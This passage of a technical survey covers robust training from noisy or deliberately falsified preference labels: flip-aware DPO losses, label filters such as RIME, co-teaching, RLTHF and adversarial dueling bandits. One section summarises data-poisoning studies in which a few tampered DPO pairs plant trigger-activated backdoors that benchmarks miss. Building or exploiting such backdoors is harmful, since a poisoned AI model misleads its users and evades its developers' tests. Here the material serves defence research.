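Overcorrection can be worse than no correction. If the loss is set for 30% flips and the real rate is 10%, its expected value is 1.5T − 0.5R. No finite gap then minimises the loss on any pair where more than 70% of labels agree, so the model becomes more and more confident. In Luo and colleagues' simulations with no flips, robust DPO had a relative error of 0.445, compared with 0.162 for DPO. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a reward-design task, where plain DPO beat the robust methods when there was no noise. For robust DPO it is safer to assume too few errors, since that only leaves part of the bias in place,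 whereas for Nowak's search and HSBC it was safer to assume too many.

A loss that assumes one average flip rate for the whole dataset corrects by the wrong amount when the rate varies between pairs. Suppose half the labels come from random questions with 10% flips and half from selected questions with 30%, and the loss assumes 20% throughout. If T is the loss on the true label and R the loss on the reversed one, the expected loss is 0.83T + 0.17R on the selected pairs, which is undercorrected, and 1.17T − 0.17R on the random pairs, which is overcorrected. An active learner knows how it chose each pair, so it could estimate a separate rate for each group by having someone trusted recheck a sample. Separate rates wouldn't help against flips aimed at particular pairs, though. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), a noise-cancelling version of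 DPO did well with random flips but not with targeted ones.

### FA-DPO: a flip probability for each pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, replace the single error rate with an estimate for each pair. Their method, Flipping-Aware DPO or FA-DPO, assumes that a label arises in two stages. A person first chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, and then some outside influence, such as distraction or tampering, may reverse the choice. If ε is now the flip probability for this particular pair, the loss is

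−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

This is Crowd-BT's formula with a reliability of 1 − ε, except that the reliability belongs to the pair instead of the annotator. When ε is 10% and the model gives the reported winner a 1% chance, the gradient with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.07, compared with 0.99 for cross-entropy. When the model gives the reported winner a 50% chance, the magnitude is 0.40, compared with 0.50, so uncertain pairs keep most of their influence. A pair with an ε of 50% has no effect, and above 50% the label counts as evidence for the other option.

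Chowdhury and colleagues had rejected the single-rate version of this loss as biased because its average doesn't equal the clean loss. But with the right ε and enough data, the same preference probabilities minimise both losses. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, a method of this type had a slightly lower relative error than robust DPO (0.385 against 0.406 with random flips).

FA-DPO estimates ε by logistic regression on six features of the pair. These are the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, of their log-probabilities under the language model, and of their implicit rewards. Training has three steps:

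1. The language model trains with ordinary DPO for a while, so that it has some idea of which responses are better.
2. The flip model trains on a few small batches while the language model stays fixed.
3. The language model trains on a few small batches while the flip model stays fixed, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.

In one test with 20% of preferences flipped, the warm-up in step 1 raised accuracy from 85% to 99% and the win rate from 57% to 70%, with the other settings unchanged.

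Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on UltraFeedback and HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's dialogue data in which the chosen and rejected responses differ sharply. They first removed UltraFeedback pairs with similar scores, leaving 42,400 of 61,100. The table shows results with 40% of labels flipped. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly, and win rate is measured against the model before preference training.

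| Model and dataset | Accuracy: DPO | Accuracy: robust DPO | Accuracy: FA-DPO | Win rate: DPO | Win rate: robust DPO | Win rate: FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% | 64.4% | 57.8% | 69.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 58.6% | 56.8% | 98.8% | 26.9% | 54.1% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0% | 64.0% | 78.9% | 56.1% | 55.9% | 68.5% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 63.1% | 78.5% | 35.4% | 36.7% | 59.0% |

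These gains are large, but the simulated flips suited the method. Xu and colleagues created them with another logistic model that used the same kinds of features, and flipped every pair whose predicted flip probability was above 80%. The wrong labels therefore filled a particular region, such as pairs with long responses, and a flip model that found the region could reverse nearly all of them. The researchers made the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features, but its accuracy with Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback was still higher with 40% flips than with 10%, which suggests that these flips were easy to recognise. Human errors are unlikely to follow such a sharp boundary.

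With no added flips, FA-DPO reached 73% accuracy on that dataset, compared with 68% for DPO, and both had a win rate of 67%. This comparison is the closest the study comes to a test on naturally occurring errors.

### Can it tell a flipped label from an unusual preference?

A learner can't tell from the labels on one pair how many were flipped. If 74% of choices really favour A and no labels are flipped, 74% of labels will favour A. The same 74% would result if 90% of choices favour A and a fifth of the labels are flipped. Luo and colleagues proved a limit on detecting a flip from a single label. When flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, even a learner that knows the true reward gap will misjudge whether a label was flipped at least 12% of the time at a gap of 2, and at least 45% of the time at a gap of 0.2.

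FA-DPO avoids this problem by assuming that flips depend on its six features in a simple way, while preferences can depend on anything in the text. It can therefore treat disagreement as error when the disagreement follows those features. For example, if a minority of annotators like long answers, FA-DPO can treat their labels as flips when the two answers differ a lot in length, much as Crowd-BT reverses the labels of people with minority tastes.

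The features also can't represent some real biases. All six stay the same if the two responses swap places, so the flip model can learn that people make mistakes when lengths differ, but not that they wrongly favour the longer response. It has to give the same flip probability whether the longer response is better or worse, although the bias causes errors only when the longer response is worse.

FA-DPO's guarantees don't remove the ambiguity, because each assumes that one of its two models is right. The language model provably learns the right preferences if the flip probabilities are right, and the flip model provably converges quickly to the right values if the language model's preferences are right. In practice, errors in each model affect the training of the other. FA-DPO also shares Crowd-BT's mirror-image problem, and starting with ordinary DPO favours the correct solution only if most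 of the labels are honest.

Flipped labels are much harder to detect when the flips are random. In Luo and colleagues' language-model tests, RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped labels and 11 to 13% of the correct ones, so at least half of its flags were wrong. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO gave a flipped pair a higher flip score than an unflipped one 73% of the time. Cho and colleagues warn that a high score shows only which update the current model supports and doesn't prove the label is wrong.

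Asking the same person about similar pairs would help separate mistakes from stable preferences, but FA-DPO's features don't include who gave the label.

### Which losses have been tried with active querying

The tests of label smoothing, mean absolute error, IPO, robust DPO and FA-DPO described here all used fixed datasets. Most active learners in earlier sections used ordinary cross-entropy. Crowd-BT is the main exception, since Chen and colleagues tested its flip-tolerant formula while choosing both pairs and annotators. Their results are encouraging for FA-DPO's formula, but not for its way of estimating flips from features of the pair.

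Flipped labels would be harder for FA-DPO to identify in an active loop. Early on, the language model has seen few labels, so its disagreement with a label is weak evidence of a flip. Even on a fixed dataset, RW-DPO's flags became more accurate after a second pass through the data. If a poor early model reverses a correct label, that mistake will also affect which questions are asked next.

The loss also affects which pairs the learner selects for labeling. Mean absolute error makes the model too confident about close comparisons, as does robust DPO when its assumed error rate is too high, so uncertainty sampling would skip pairs that still need labels. One option is to train two models, one with a loss that recovers probabilities, for selecting pairs, and another with a more robust loss, for the final rewards. This would take more computation, but it would keep a mistake in the robust loss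 from affecting which pairs get labeled.

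## Filtering and correcting suspect labels

A robust loss gives suspicious labels less influence on the model, while a filter leaves them out of training. Some filters also reverse the labels that look most clearly wrong.

### Why a surprising label is suspect

Most filters rely on the small-loss principle, which is that neural networks learn patterns shared by many labels before they memorise exceptions. If slips reverse 30 of every 100 labels on similar pairs, the 70 correct labels outweigh the other 30 in the weight updates, so early in training the network predicts the right winner even on pairs with a wrong label. The wrong labels then have a higher loss than the correct ones. If training continues long enough, a large network memorises the wrong labels too, and the difference in loss disappears.

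High loss is a useful but far from perfect sign of a wrong label. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, randomly flipped 40% of the labels in a set of chatbot preferences and trained an ordinary reward model on them. Of the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, 78% had flipped labels.

Errors that follow a pattern are harder to find by their loss. If annotators regularly choose the longer of two similar answers, the network can learn that habit as quickly as a real preference, so the labels that result from the habit have a low loss.

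### How RIME sorts its labels

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) applied the principle to preference-based reinforcement learning. It measures the divergence between each label and the reward model's prediction. When the label names a winner, this divergence equals the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that winner. The loss is 0.05 when p is 95%, 0.69 when p is 50% and 3.0 when p is 5%.

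Each time RIME updates the reward model, it sorts all the labels collected so far into three groups:

- It trusts labels with a loss below a lower threshold and trains on them as they are.
- It reverses labels with a loss above an upper threshold and trains on the reversed versions. This threshold is fixed at about 6.9, so a label has to name a winner to which the model gave less than a 1 in 1,000 chance.
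- It leaves out the labels in between, but a later update can bring them back.

The lower threshold moves during training. Its formula is

−ln ρ + ρ/2 + β × s

Here ρ is the largest loss among the labels used in the last update, s is the standard deviation of the losses, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training.

The first two terms come from a short proof. If every correct label has a loss of at most ρ, the model gives the true winner a probability of at least e^−ρ and the loser at most 1 − e^−ρ. A reversed label therefore has a loss of at least −ln(1 − e^−ρ), which is close to −ln ρ + ρ/2 when ρ is small. When ρ is 0.5, the model gives correct labels a probability of at least 61% and reversed labels at most 39%, so reversed labels have a loss of at least 0.93.

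This bound separates the two kinds of label only if ρ is below 0.69. That condition is hard to meet during training, because the model must already predict the right winner on every correctly labelled pair.

The last term makes the filter more lenient early on and when the agent starts behaving in new ways and the losses become more varied. By the end of training, the threshold had settled at 0.97 on a walking task and 0.71 on a button-pressing task, which means RIME leaves out labels whose probability under the model is below 38% on the first task and 49% on the second.

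RIME also warm-starts the reward model. Before any labels arrive, the agent gets a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, and the reward model learns to predict it. The agent then loses less of what it has learned when training on human preferences begins. Cheng and colleagues also expect a warm-started model to filter labels better than a randomly initialized one, although the exploration reward contains no information about what people want.

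### What RIME gained, and what it cost in labels

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six tasks. In three (Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped), a simulated robot had to walk or run. In the other three, a robot arm had to press a button, sweep a ball into a hole or hammer in a screw. A simulated teacher reversed up to 30% of labels at random. Every method chose its questions by ensemble disagreement.

RIME beat PEBBLE, which has no filter, on five tasks and tied with it on Cheetah when results were averaged over five error rates. Its average return on Quadruped was 416, compared with 209 for PEBBLE. On the button-pressing task, RIME succeeded 86% of the time and PEBBLE 50%.

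SURF, RUNE and MRN were designed to need fewer labels than PEBBLE, but they had lower averages than PEBBLE on all six tasks. SURF, for instance, uses the reward model to label extra pairs, which can multiply the effect of a wrong answer.

The table shows four of the tasks, with 30% of labels wrong. The fourth row is a simpler filter that drops the labels with the highest loss, up to 30% of all labels.

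| Method | Walker, return | Quadruped, return | Button, success | Hammer, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| PEBBLE with label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| PEBBLE with mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| PEBBLE, dropping high-loss labels | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Simply dropping the most surprising labels did nearly as well as RIME on Quadruped and the button task, helped by a limit on the share of labels dropped that matched the true error rate. RIME had a clearer lead on Walker and the hammer task, but its hammer results varied widely between runs.

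All the parts of RIME contributed to its score on Walker. It scored 741 with both the warm start and the two thresholds, 457 with only the thresholds, and 483 with only the warm start. The best of five fixed values for the lower threshold scored 468.

RIME needed more labels as the error rate rose. With 500 labels on Walker, it scored 909 at 10% errors, 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. The 741 in the table is its score at 30% errors with 1,000 labels. On the hammer task, Cheng and colleagues gave it 20,000 labels at the lowest error rates and 80,000 at 30%.

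When more than 30% of the labels were wrong, extra labels helped much less. On Walker with 40% of labels wrong, going from 1,000 labels to 10,000 raised the return only from 498 to 555. Random errors should largely average out over that many labels, so the filter's mistakes may have limited the return.

### Five students and a backflip

Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The students knew only the goal, and they judged pairs of clips from RIME and PEBBLE in shuffled order without knowing which method had produced each pair. With 100 labels, RIME did much better than PEBBLE, and the robot trained with it learned to do several backflips in a row.

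Nearly 40% of the students' labels contradicted a reward function written by experts. RIME performed poorly with 40% random errors on Walker, even with ten times as many labels, so the students' errors were probably less harmful than random ones. The students may have erred mostly on clips that were about equally good, or the backflip may be easier to learn.

A label that contradicts the reward function is not necessarily wrong. Yang and colleagues found that human labels for the pen-twirling hand contradicted the task's reward in 60% of pairs in one dataset and 55% in another. Random guesses would contradict it about 50% of the time, so the 60% figure suggests that the annotators were judging something other than what the reward measured.

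### Errors that depend on the pair

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME with errors that fell on particular kinds of pairs. They used the same three walking and running tasks, with 10 to 40% of labels wrong and five runs for each setting. The kinds of noise included:

- Similarity noise makes errors more likely when two clips are alike. One version compares the clips directly, and another compares compressed descriptions of them produced by a neural network.
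- Magnitude noise makes errors more likely when the clips differ a lot in how hard the robot drives its joints, because jerky movement is difficult to judge.
- Margin noise reverses the labels on the pairs for which the current reward model predicts the most nearly equal rewards.
- Hybrid noise combines margin noise with similarity or magnitude noise.

The table gives the average return with 30% of labels wrong. Similarity here means direct comparison of the clips.

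| Noise | HalfCheetah: RIME | HalfCheetah: PEBBLE | Walker: RIME | Walker: PEBBLE | Quadruped: RIME | Quadruped: PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 473 | 466 | 363 | 535 | 313 | 130 |
| Similarity | 381 | 399 | 517 | 361 | 214 | 136 |
| Magnitude | 440 | 307 | 625 | 209 | 216 | 127 |
| Margin | 182 | 322 | 498 | 280 | 195 | 146 |
| Similarity and margin | 295 | 514 | 369 | 391 | 156 | 154 |

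Margin noise cut RIME's return on HalfCheetah from 473 to 182. The filter's thresholds help explain the drop. When the model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, a false label has a loss of 0.69. That was just below the final threshold on the button task and well below the one on Walker, so RIME accepts false labels on the pairs where the model's predictions are closest to 50%. Uncertainty sampling selects these same pairs.

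Margin noise is harsher than most human error. It reverses every label on the pairs that the model scores closest together, while a person who couldn't tell which option was better would be wrong only about half the time. It is more like human error when a shared habit leads most people to choose wrongly on close pairs.

Across all noise levels, RIME performed worse under feature-dependent noise than under uniform noise in 65 of 96 comparisons. The 96 comparisons include the noisiest settings, where RIME often failed to learn much under either type of noise. They also include a hybrid noise that Li and colleagues tuned separately for each task and error rate, which probably makes feature-dependent noise look a little worse than it otherwise would.

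Walker was the exception. With 30% of labels wrong, RIME did better there under most kinds of feature-dependent noise than under uniform noise, largely because its score under the latter was only 363. It had scored 741 in Cheng and colleagues' own test, which used the same error rate and number of labels. Results from a few runs of these tasks are evidently hard to reproduce.

Methods without a filter often did better than RIME. Li and colleagues compared it with three of them, PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, and report that in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped, RIME wasn't consistently the best. The final returns in their tables put these figures at 81%, 50% and 28%. If all four methods were equally good, RIME would fail to come first 75% of the time, so both sets of figures count against it only on HalfCheetah.

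RIME had a higher final return than PEBBLE alone in 13 of 32 comparisons on HalfCheetah, 21 on Walker and 28 on Quadruped. It also did better on the button task at a 30% error rate under all five kinds of noise tested with both methods. The filter usually helped, but on some tasks it increased the harm from structured errors.

Filtering is much easier when you know which pairs are likely to be mislabeled. On Walker, Li and colleagues put the errors in labels for pairs of similar clips, then gave those labels less weight. When they also knew the overall error rate, this consistently beat plain RIME. An engineer would first have to find out where annotators make mistakes, perhaps by rechecking a sample.

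### Errors from vision-language teachers

A vision-language model, which can read images and text, can provide labels in place of the human teacher. Li and colleagues asked three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL to compare images of CartPole, a task in which a cart must keep a pole upright. The table also shows agents trained with random errors at the same rate. Returns closer to zero are better. The results for the two larger models come from single runs.

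| Teacher | Labels wrong | Return with its labels | Return with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| 32 billion parameters | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| 72 billion parameters | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |

The smallest model's labels were almost as bad as coin flips, yet the agent still learned to balance the pole fairly well. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, such as poles leaning at similar angles to the left and right. Reversing the label on such a pair changes the reward model very little, and the labels on clearly different images were mostly right. But at the lower error rates, random errors did less harm than the models' own errors.

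In a harder task, where a robot arm pushes a football into a goal, the three models were wrong 46%, 36% and 30% of the time, and none of the agents solved the task. In one pair, the ball was already in the goal, but the model treated it as out of view. A similarity rule wouldn't catch such a serious mistake about an easy pair. Current models are well ahead of these three and probably make fewer such errors.

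### A surprising label may be the one worth having

An active learner selects queries for which its prediction is uncertain or may be wrong. A label that contradicts the prediction may be a mistake or the correction the query was meant to obtain, and the loss is the same in both cases.

After the early misclick, the toy chatbot model predicted only a 14% chance that people would prefer an answer they actually prefer 60% of the time. A label for that answer has a loss of 1.95, and a label for the other answer has a loss of 0.15. A filter with a threshold of 0.97 would therefore remove every label that could correct the model and keep every label that seems to confirm it. RIME's early leniency reduces this risk only if the correcting labels arrive early enough.

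Filtering also removes honest disagreement. If people split 70 to 30 on a pair and the model has learned this split, a minority label has a loss of 1.20. The same filter drops those labels, and the model comes to predict unanimous agreement on the pair. RIME's main tests couldn't show this problem because the simulated teacher always preferred the better clip before any labels were flipped.

A label that contradicts the model's prediction is more likely to be wrong when the model's confidence is well founded. If every model in an ensemble predicts that A will win and the person picks B, the label is probably wrong. But choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement rarely selects such cases. If half the models give A a 90% chance and half give it 10%, both answers have a loss of 0.69 under the average prediction, so the filter can't use loss to distinguish a wrong label from a correct one.

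It therefore makes more sense to judge a label after the learner has collected others on similar pairs. RIME does this when it sorts all its old labels again. This check can miss a wrong label that changed the model a lot when it arrived. One wrong brevity label was enough to make the toy model assign the wrong answer a 73% probability, so that label would pass a second check. Judging each label with a model trained without it would avoid this but require extra training.

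How to treat an uncertain pair also depends on who labels it. In *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on pairs of its own responses, which a reward model had ranked. They favoured pairs with low information gain, the opposite of what an active learner does. After three rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 was 13.0%, compared with 9.1% for ordinary DPO.

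Both rules can be sensible. An unfamiliar pair is worth showing to a person, who may know the answer. Having a reward model label the pair is much less useful if that model learned from the same data and has the same gaps, because its label adds no new information and is more likely to be wrong.

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) introduces SARA, which separates all the preferred clips from all the rejected ones and learns a summary of each group instead of judging labels one at a time. An agent's reward is the similarity between its behaviour and the summary of preferred clips. Performance was stable with up to 20% of labels flipped and fell at 40%.

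SARA ignores which clips people compared with each other, so a good clip that lost to an excellent one counts as rejected. Rajaram and colleagues designed SARA for fixed datasets. They consider RIME hard to adapt to such datasets because RIME collects labels during training. How well SARA would work with active querying is an open question.

### Letting models check each other

A model that filters its own training data tends to keep the labels that agree with its mistakes. Co-teaching tries to prevent this by training several models and using each one to select the labels that another trains on.

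*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) uses three reward models with different starting weights. From each batch, the first model selects the 60% of labels with the lowest loss and passes them to the second. The second does the same for the third, and the third for the first. Like RIME, TREND chooses its questions by ensemble disagreement. It also starts with one to three expert demonstrations of the task, which the agent imitates before and during training.

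TREND succeeded more than 80% of the time on three robot-arm tasks when 40% of the labels were wrong. Much of this success came from the demonstrations. On the button task, PEBBLE failed completely, co-teaching alone succeeded about 40% of the time, and co-teaching with one demonstration succeeded about 90% of the time. PEBBLE with the same demonstration no longer failed completely but still did poorly.

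On the hammer task, about 80% of the labels that the models selected were correct, up from 60% before filtering. Out of 100 labels, the filter therefore kept about 48 correct and 12 wrong, and rejected about 12 correct and 28 wrong. When each model selected its own labels, the agent did worse than with co-teaching but better than PEBBLE.

Huang and colleagues also tried labels from Gemini-1.5-Flash, a vision-language model whose labels were wrong 36.4% of the time on a drawer-opening task. The agent opened the drawer about 20% of the time without a filter, 40% with one demonstration added and 90% with TREND. On the other two tasks, where up to half the labels were wrong, TREND performed poorly too.

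Co-teaching has also helped reward models for language. Zhang and colleagues trained two such models that exchange their low-loss pairs, starting each round with pairs that have a wide reward gap and moving on to closer ones. With 40% of labels flipped, the models scored 74.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. A single model trained in the same order without a filter scored 71.5%, and one that filtered its own labels did even worse, at 67.6%.

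*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) found a smaller benefit from co-teaching when reward models learned from flipped labels. On UltraFeedback, models trained with co-teaching explained 41.6% of the variation in the true scores, compared with 39.5% for ordinary training. The gains on two other datasets were about 3 points.

Co-teaching works best when the models make different mistakes. Randomly flipped labels affect each model a little differently, but if the errors follow a pattern in the data, all three models can learn that pattern and accept the same false labels. Li and colleagues left TREND out of their study because its code wasn't public, so its performance under feature-dependent noise is unknown.

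### Asking again about suspect labels

A second answer can show whether a surprising label was the labeler's mistake or a correction to the model. In the earlier example, where labelers slipped 10% of the time and the model was 95% sure of A, a label for B had a 68% chance of being wrong. Dropping all such labels would also discard the third that are correct. If a second person judges the pair independently, another vote for B cuts the chance of error to 19%, and a vote for A raises it to 95%. Only about 14 in 100 labels on such pairs would need this check.

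*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) builds its labelling process around such checks. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on the result. The learner then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with their labels. It automatically reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly and sends the next most doubtful ones to people. The next round of training uses the corrected labels and the AI labels that seem most reliable.

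On HH-RLHF, this raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%, with people labelling 6% of the data. On summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0%, with people labelling 7%. Sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to people improved accuracy only marginally. The 89.6% on HH-RLHF is far above the rate at which people agree with that dataset's original labels, so the test labels were probably much more consistent than ordinary human judgements.

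The improvement depended on both the human labels and how the learner used them. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, accuracy began at 75.0%. After five rounds it was 75.7% with no human labels and 87.7% with the full method. It reached only 75.8% when the learner collected human labels but didn't give them extra weight or keep doubtful AI labels out of training, since a few corrections have little effect if the errors they contradict stay in the training data.

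Reversing labels without asking is riskier when the labels came from people. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) compares human choices with scores derived from a model, and the two matched on about 68% of pairs. Where they differed, training on the model's choices gave better results than training on the human ones. Some of those human choices may have been mistakes, but others may have reflected tastes that the scores leave out.

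## Learning when some answers are deliberately false

Filters and robust losses work best when wrong labels stand out. Someone who lies on purpose can keep the labels as a whole looking normal by answering most questions honestly and lying only about the pairs where it matters most. This is harder to handle than an annotator who reverses every answer, because a reliability model can learn to flip those answers back. Theorists therefore look for learning rules that limit the damage from any set of false answers up to a certain size.

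### What an adversary can see and change

The difficulty of learning from false answers depends on when the adversary decides which ones to falsify. Suppose a learner is comparing ten chatbot responses, which make 45 possible pairs. A weak adversary decides which comparisons to falsify before the learner picks a pair, so many of its lies fall on pairs the learner never asks about. A strong adversary sees the chosen pair and the honest answer, then decides whether to reverse it. Di, He and Gu (2024) study the strong version in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* because they consider it closer to real attacks.

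A dishonest annotator is usually a strong adversary, because they read both responses and know which one they prefer before they click. If the learner selects pairs actively, the annotator can also guess from those pairs where the learner's predictions are uncertain.

The adversary's other limit is its corruption budget, the largest number of answers it can reverse. In live querying, the budget is C answers over the whole run of T questions. For a dataset already collected, it is K labels, and the adversary can study the whole dataset before choosing which ones to reverse. HSBC, the voting method for discarding reward functions, instead assumes a limit on the share of false answers in every batch. A total budget is harder on the learner because the adversary can use all of it in the first few batches.

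### How much damage poisoned preference data does

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) measured the damage from tampering with a small share of the preference pairs used to train language models with DPO. It tested 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers could change prompts and responses as well as labels, which gave them more power than a dishonest annotator has. The tampering taught the models to misbehave only when a prompt contained a trigger phrase.

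With 3% of the pairs poisoned, the trigger made models more often mention a chosen name or topic, such as Tesla or immigration. Averaged over four targets, the increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B to 82 in Qwen-1.5-14B. With 5% of the pairs poisoned, the trigger cut helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points, on a scale where Llama-3-8B normally scores about 63. Honesty scores fell by at most 12 points.

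Larger models weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average increase in mentions was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 31 at 7 billion, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In the Yi-1.5 family, the larger model resisted better. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost exactly like unpoisoned ones, so ordinary tests would probably have missed the poisoning.

The damage grew faster than the amount of poison. On Llama-3-8B, each extra percentage point of poisoned pairs multiplied mentions of Tesla by about four. By this fit, poisoning 0.1% of the pairs would raise the rate of mentions only from about 0.06% to 0.07%. That small increase seems at odds with Fu and colleagues' conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially.

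Changing the loss did little to help. In a test on Llama-2-7B, the trigger cut helpfulness and harmlessness scores by an average of 30 points after DPO, 29 after robust DPO and 23 after IPO. The drop was smaller with IPO, but the poison also changed that model's behaviour more when the trigger was absent. The result for robust DPO is unsurprising because nearly all the labels on prompts with the trigger favour the worse response, and a correction for a small average error rate can't reverse them.

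*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar problem with 10% of DPO pairs poisoned. The poisoned pairs made two models criticise AI on related prompts when nobody had asked for an opinion. Their scores on an HH-RLHF benchmark still improved, so a developer who checked only the benchmark would have missed the problem. The models learned the false preference only partially, as they ranked the poisoned responses higher but didn't reliably write such responses on new prompts.

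Both studies used fixed datasets, so they measure what false preferences can do to a model but not whether active querying makes it worse.

### Dueling bandits and regret

Much of the theory on deliberately false answers to live queries concerns dueling bandits, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options, shows them to someone and sees which one they choose. Theorists judge the learner by its regret, the total amount by which the options it showed fell short of the best one available.

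In *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Gaillard (2022) measure the shortfall by how often the best option would win. If it beats A 60% of the time and B 80% of the time, its advantages over an even chance are 0.1 and 0.3, and showing A against B adds their average, 0.2, to the shortfall. Showing the best option against itself adds nothing. This definition needs a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one more than half the time. Groups whose majority preferences form a cycle, like the three that ranked A, B and C differently, don't have one.

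Regret of order √T means that quadrupling the number of questions, T, doubles the total shortfall, so the average per question halves. Regret that grows more slowly than T is called sublinear, and its average falls towards zero as T grows. If regret grows in proportion to T, the average does not shrink, because the learner keeps making mistakes that add to the shortfall.

Low regret suits a chatbot that shows pairs of responses to real users, since each poor response makes a user's experience worse. Training an accurate reward model with few labels is a different goal, because showing a terrible response does no harm if the label is useful. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiment, picking two responses that were both likely to be good, as low-regret methods do, produced a worse reward model than picking at random. The defences against lying still matter for reward models, because training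 one also requires estimating preferences from answers that may be false.

### From multiplying the damage to adding it

Agarwal and colleagues (2021) studied dueling bandits with a weak adversary. As Saha and Gaillard summarize the result, C false answers add regret of order n²C/Δ, where n is the number of options and Δ is the best option's smallest advantage. With ten options and an advantage of 0.1, each false answer adds 1,000 to the regret bound, up to a constant factor. The bound is sublinear only if the share of false answers stays far below Δ/n², which is 0.1% in this example.

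Saha and Gaillard reduced the penalty to 2C. Their algorithm, Versatile-DB, treats each comparison as a game between two players. Each player picks one option and incurs a loss if the other player's option wins. Both players run an ordinary bandit algorithm, which gradually lowers the chance of picking options that lose. The algorithm divides each loss by the probability of picking that option, to make up for options it rarely tries.

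Each player faces an opponent whose choices keep changing, so the outcomes don't follow a fixed pattern even when everyone is honest. Saha and Gaillard therefore use a bandit algorithm that works even when outcomes aren't random, so it also works when some results are falsified. The algorithm's guarantee applies to regret calculated from the results it receives. Falsifying C results changes that regret by at most C, so the proof adds C when it moves from true results to falsified ones and another C when it moves back, which gives the 2C.

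For ten options, nine of which lose to the best by 0.1, the full regret bound after a million questions is about 6,100 + 2C. The learner doesn't need to know C, which counts every falsified comparison with the best option, including those the learner never asked for. Falsifying the best option's results against all nine rivals in a single round therefore adds nine to C. If C is 10,000, the bound is about 26,100, compared with a regret of 100,000 from never showing the best option.

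The experiments test Versatile-DB against milder corruption than the theory covers. With ten options and either 20% or 40% of answers reversed at random, it had the lowest regret of five algorithms. Random reversals at these rates shrink an advantage of 0.1 to 0.06 or 0.02, so the best option still wins most often, but someone who chose which answers to reverse could make that option lose.

Versatile-DB also learns about each option separately. That works for ten search engines but not for chatbot responses, which are nearly all new.

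### RCDB limits the influence of each answer

Di and colleagues extended the theory to options described by features. Their algorithm, robust contextual dueling bandits (RCDB), assumes that an option's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, as in the toy chatbot model. A strong adversary can reverse up to C answers.

RCDB fits the feature weights θ to all the answers so far by solving

Σ w(y − p)x = λθ

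The left side adds up the pushes from individual labels, where x is the feature difference, p is the Bradley–Terry probability and y is the reported answer. The right side pulls the feature weights slightly towards zero. The new part is w, the amount of trust that RCDB gives each label. It depends on how uncertain the pair's reward gap was when the learner asked:

u = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x)

w = min{1, α/u}

Here Σ is the running information matrix, and α is a threshold the engineer sets. Suppose α is 0.2 and the learner has already asked many questions about accuracy but hardly any about brevity. The table shows what happens to the next label, omitting a constant that scales all the information.

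| Next pair | Information so far | Uncertainty, u | Trust, w | w × u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: responses differ by one point of accuracy | 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Unfamiliar: responses differ by one point of brevity | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

RCDB gives the familiar pair's label full weight because that label can't move the estimate far. The unfamiliar pair's label could move it ten times as far, so RCDB reduces its influence by 80%. For any pair, w × u is at most α, so C false answers can shift the estimate by at most αC in total, on the same scale as the uncertainty.

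RCDB doesn't distinguish false answers from honest ones, so an honest answer about brevity also loses 80% of its influence. This slows learning. With the trust weights, the learner needs about 41 labels, instead of 24, to raise the information on brevity from 1 to 25, the point at which a label gets full trust.

The threshold α should be lower when more false answers are expected. Di and colleagues set it in proportion to √d/C, so that the shift from false answers, αC, is about as large as the ordinary random error in the estimate. With five features, and again leaving out the constant, α is about 0.2 for 11 false answers and about 0.02 for 100. At the lower value, the learner discounts far more of its labels.

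### Which pair RCDB asks about

RCDB picks the pair with the highest value of

estimated reward of A + estimated reward of B + β × u

β sets how much the learner values uncertainty. The rule looks for two responses that both seem good and whose reward gap is still unclear.

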